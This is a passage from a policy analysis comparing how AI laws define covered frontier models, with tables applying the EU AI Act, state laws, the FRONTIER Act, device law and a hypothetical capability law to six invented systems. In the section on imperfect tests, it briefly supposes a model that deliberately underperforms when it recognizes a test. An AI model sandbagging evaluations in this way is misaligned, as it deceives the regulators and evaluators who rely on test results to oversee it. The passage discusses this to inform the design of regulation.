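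Sacks repeated the objection on November 30, arguing that fixed compliance costs would hurt smaller firms more than rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, which is a fair reason to doubt that 10^25 still marks the frontier. But a threshold close to the largest training runs would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

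Safety advocates had the opposite worry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft "remarkably rigid" because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for the outside evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could impose stronger rules. Hashim found this indefensible coming from Anthropic, whose cofounder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without any human help within a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

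This complaint was more about the standards that covered companies must meet than about the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework is more flexible about the threshold than the critics' description of the draft might suggest. It recommends that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and says that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models need less compute. It doesn't say whether the agency could change the criteria itself or would have to ask Congress.

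Anthropic responded within days, saying that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider how much death, injury or damage the draft counts as catastrophic, since the company had taken those thresholds from California law. Lowering them would extend the law to smaller harms, but developers below the compute, revenue and spending thresholds would still be exempt.

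## The same systems under each definition

Six invented systems show how much the definitions differ. Each comes from a different company that has trained no other model and meets every revenue and spending test.

- The ordinary model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train but is no better than many older models.
- The distilled model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It learned from the outputs of another company's model and matches a frontier model at finding software flaws.
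- The upgraded model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Since releasing it, its developer has given it a command line and a hundred times more inference compute for each task, but has not retrained it. It can now find serious software flaws, which it could not do at release.
- The biology model took 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it on protein and DNA sequences, and designs new proteins.
- The in-house model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is among the most capable in the world, but only its developer's staff use it.
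- The X-ray model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It can do many things, but its developer markets it to hospitals for reading X-rays.

The last column of the table applies a hypothetical capability law, which covers any model that can find serious unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, or guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. In the EU column, "yes" means the model is in the top tier of general-purpose models.

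| System | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Device law | Capability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled model | Only if designated | No | No | No | Yes |
| Upgraded model | Yes, unless rebutted | No | No | No | Only if retested |
| Biology model | Only if designated | No | No | No | Depends on the wording |
| In-house model | Depends on its use | Yes | Almost certainly | No | Yes, if someone tests it |
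| X-ray model | As a medical device, from August 2028 | No | No | Yes, but the class is unclear | No |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover the ordinary model, which poses no special danger, but miss the distilled and upgraded models, which do pose one. The capability law covers the distilled and upgraded models and excludes the ordinary one.

### Why some answers are uncertain

The ordinary model's test results should be enough to rebut the EU presumption. The upgraded model's developer might also have rebutted it before adding the command line. If the new abilities were a substantial change, the developer would then have to notify the Commission again.

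The distilled and biology models are below the EU threshold, so the Commission would have to designate them. The Act compares models with the most advanced general-purpose ones, and a model that matches them at only one skill may not qualify. The distilled model's popularity could count in favor of designation. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Commission can consider whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, for instance through at least 10,000 registered business users. A cheap model that finds bugs could well attract that many. For the biology model, as for ESM3, the Commission would first have to accept that it is general-purpose.

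The EU's answer for the in-house model is clear if the company sells a service that depends on it, but unclear if the company uses it only to design its next model.

The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". It would probably still cover a model that a company kept in one research building, since American courts read that phrase broadly and the bill has several rules about internal use. For example, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers must also register with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of them, so the public would learn that such a company was regulated even if people never heard of its model.

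Device law clearly covers the X-ray model. The American exclusion for software that advises clinicians doesn't apply to it because it analyzes medical images. Its class is harder to predict. Software with a narrower task, such as detecting lung nodules, can be in class II, but a product marketed as able to read any X-ray for any disease might match no existing type. It would then be in class III unless the FDA granted a De Novo request. The other five models are outside device law, assuming their developers claim no medical purpose. If Martin and Peile are right that a chatbot's design can show a medical purpose, the ordinary and upgraded models might be devices too.

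Under the capability law, the upgraded model would have been found harmless at release. The law would cover it only if someone tested it again with the command line and the extra inference compute. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the first test to use the best tools available at the time, since customers can often add such tools themselves.

Whether the definition covers the biology model depends on the word "amateur". The model produces sequences rather than instructions, so an amateur might get little from it, while a trained virologist could use it to design something dangerous. A law that also counted help to experts would be more likely to cover the model, but it would cover many ordinary research tools as well.

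The in-house model has the ability, but outsiders can't test it without the developer's cooperation. The law would need to require the developer to run the tests or let a regulator run them.

### Joining criteria with "or" and "and"

A law can use more than one criterion. If it joins them with "or", it covers any model that meets at least one, which closes gaps but makes the regulated class larger. Joining them with "and" covers only models that meet them all and has the opposite effects. California's SB 1047 changed from "or" to "and" as it moved through the legislature.

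The next table joins the American compute threshold to the capability law in both ways.

| System | More than 10^26 operations or a dangerous ability | More than 10^26 operations and a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Covered | Not covered |
| Distilled model | Covered | Not covered |
| Upgraded model | Covered if retested | Not covered |
| Biology model | Depends on the wording | Not covered |
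| In-house model | Covered | Covered |
| X-ray model | Not covered | Not covered |

If the definition joins its criteria with "or", the law covers every model known to be dangerous, as long as someone retests the upgraded one, but it also burdens the developer of the ordinary model. If the definition uses "and", the law spares that developer but covers only the in-house model.

The same trade-off appears when the criteria are imperfect tests. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models and 300 harmless ones, and each of two tests catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. A law that uses one test would cover 16 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. If the tests err independently, a law that covers models flagged by either test would cover about 19 dangerous models and 57 harmless ones, and a law that covers only models flagged by both would cover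 about 13 dangerous models and 3 harmless ones.

Real tests rarely err independently. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognizes a test might score low on both a hacking test and a biology test, so adding the second would catch few extra models. Compute and capability tests complement each other better because they err for different reasons. Distillation lowers a model's training compute but doesn't make a hacking test less likely to detect its abilities, and underperforming on a test doesn't change how much compute the developer used.

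The FRONTIER Act covers only a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The biology model would probably fail all three conditions, so the bill would not cover it even if training it had taken 2 × 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce also couldn't suspend it in an emergency, because that power applies only to frontier models and models derived from them.

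Tests of company size also usually apply in combination with other tests, so a company must meet both. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin said that the FRONTIER Act focuses only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That describes the higher tiers, which have the spending test, but the basic duties apply without one.

Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under such a definition, a lab that uses a powerful model in-house and sells nothing could have no duties. Bommasani and colleagues warn that measures of company size can miss important developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small organization with an influential model.

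### A compute filter followed by a capability test

The mixed definition with the most support is the one Heim and Koessler recommend, a compute filter followed by testing. For the heavier duties, this is an "and" definition, in which a model must meet both conditions, so those duties don't cover a dangerous model below the filter. Lawmakers can shrink that gap by lowering the filter, but more models would then need testing.

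The table shows three possible filters. The first two counts are Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, and the third is Epoch AI's count from May 2025.

| Filter | Which of the six models need testing | Models above the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Ordinary and in-house | About 24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Also the upgraded model | About 77 |
| 10^23 FLOP | All six | At least 324 |

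Running the tests may be the cheaper part of evaluating models. Good tests and people who can interpret the results are harder to find. GPT-6 Astra's median cost to solve the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network was $429. At that price, 12 attempts would cost about $5,000 per model, or under $2 million for 324 models. Actual costs would vary because prices differ between models and a failing model may run until it reaches the spending limit.

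Under a filter, the ordinary model's developer would know before training that it had to run the tests, but not whether the heavier duties would follow. Those duties would also start late, unless the law attached some of them, such as protecting the weights from theft, to the filter.

Brundage and colleagues mention another way to correct errors, "triaging", in which regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a threshold had caught by mistake. This would help the ordinary model's developer, but it needs a well-staffed regulator. It also would not catch dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers have no reason to come forward.

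### Several sufficient triggers

Brundage and colleagues suggest an "or" definition, which covers any system that meets at least one of a set of thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks. A threshold for hacking would cover the distilled model even if the model were mediocre at everything else.

An appendix to Brundage and colleagues' paper cites a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under that definition, a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The distilled model could qualify through the tests of high-risk abilities. Brundage and colleagues' own definition uses only general benchmarks, but it includes systems as well as models, so it could better cover the upgraded model, whose new ability comes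 from the tools and inference compute around it.

Each added trigger adds uncertainty. Lawmakers must decide which fields to include, choose a test and a passing score for each, and keep the tests and scores current. Developers must check every trigger to know whether the law applies to them. More triggers also produce more false alarms. If a law had five tests that each wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the law would cover about 14 percent of harmless models.

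Those extra models also need auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that a threshold that creates too much demand could encourage auditors to produce many poor audits. They add that small startups might give up on a product if they can't manage even a light audit. Lawmakers could limit this burden by matching a developer's duties to whatever brought its model under the law. The distilled model's developer would then have to guard against misuse for hacking but not commission a study of biological risks.

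The delay varies by trigger. A compute trigger would apply to the in-house model before training began, while a hacking trigger would apply to the distilled model only after someone had tested it, by which time thousands of people might have downloaded it.

### Separate thresholds for narrow models

A general compute threshold works badly for narrow models because models that work with different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, as Bommasani and colleagues note. The biology model used ten times as much compute as the separate threshold in Executive Order 14110, and its developer would have known that before training.

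The order applied this threshold to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", and "primarily" is the main source of uncertainty. If a developer trained a model on equal amounts of text and DNA, the wording would not settle which threshold applied. The developer might also add text to its training data until the sequences made up less than half. The definition would be clearer if it set a fixed amount of biological data or counted only the compute used on that data, but regulators would then need access to the developer's training records.

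Determining coverage requires no capability tests and takes little time, but the threshold would affect many harmless projects. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory designing enzymes for detergents could afford. Such a laboratory has no compliance department. It could manage to notify the regulator and answer a few questions about dangerous uses, but a yearly audit could end the project.

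Each field would also need its own threshold, and no practical compute threshold would cover a drug-design tool as small as MegaSyn. A law covering such tools would have to define them by their training data or by what they can produce.

### Covering models until regulators understand them

*Legal Considerations* describes an "epistemic element", borrowed from US chemicals law, that would cover models only until regulators understand them. The 10^26 threshold had a similar effect when officials chose it in 2023, because a model that size would have been well beyond any that people had studied.

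The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires permission for chemicals that are not on an official list. The list is based on familiarity rather than safety, so some of the chemicals on it may be dangerous.

An AI law based on familiarity would have the same limitation. Regulators might remove the distilled model from the regulated class while it was still dangerous, because they already understood it well from studying an equally skilled frontier model. The epistemic element therefore needs a separate rule for known dangers, such as the capability law. *Legal Considerations* counts this separation as an advantage, because regulators can deal more precisely with risks they already understand.

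The element would work better for the in-house model. Regulators can't become familiar with a model they have never examined, so its developer would have a reason to give them access. The element would also suit the ordinary model, which regulators could exempt after a brief examination showed nothing new.

Deciding what is new is harder for models than for chemicals. Officials can compare a chemical's fixed structure with a list, but retraining changes a model's weights, so a literal comparison would treat every retrained model as new. It would also treat a model upgraded without retraining as old, because its weights haven't changed. The law could let a regulator classify models through a set procedure, as *Legal Considerations* suggests, instead of relying on a proxy such as compute.

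A set procedure would leave developers uncertain, because they couldn't know before training whether the regulator would find their model familiar. It would also require open-ended study, which takes longer than a fixed test because its purpose is to find abilities that nobody has thought to test for. If a shortage of staff made the regulator miss its deadline, the delay would hold back harmless products if models stay in the class until it decides, or release models that nobody understands if they leave automatically.
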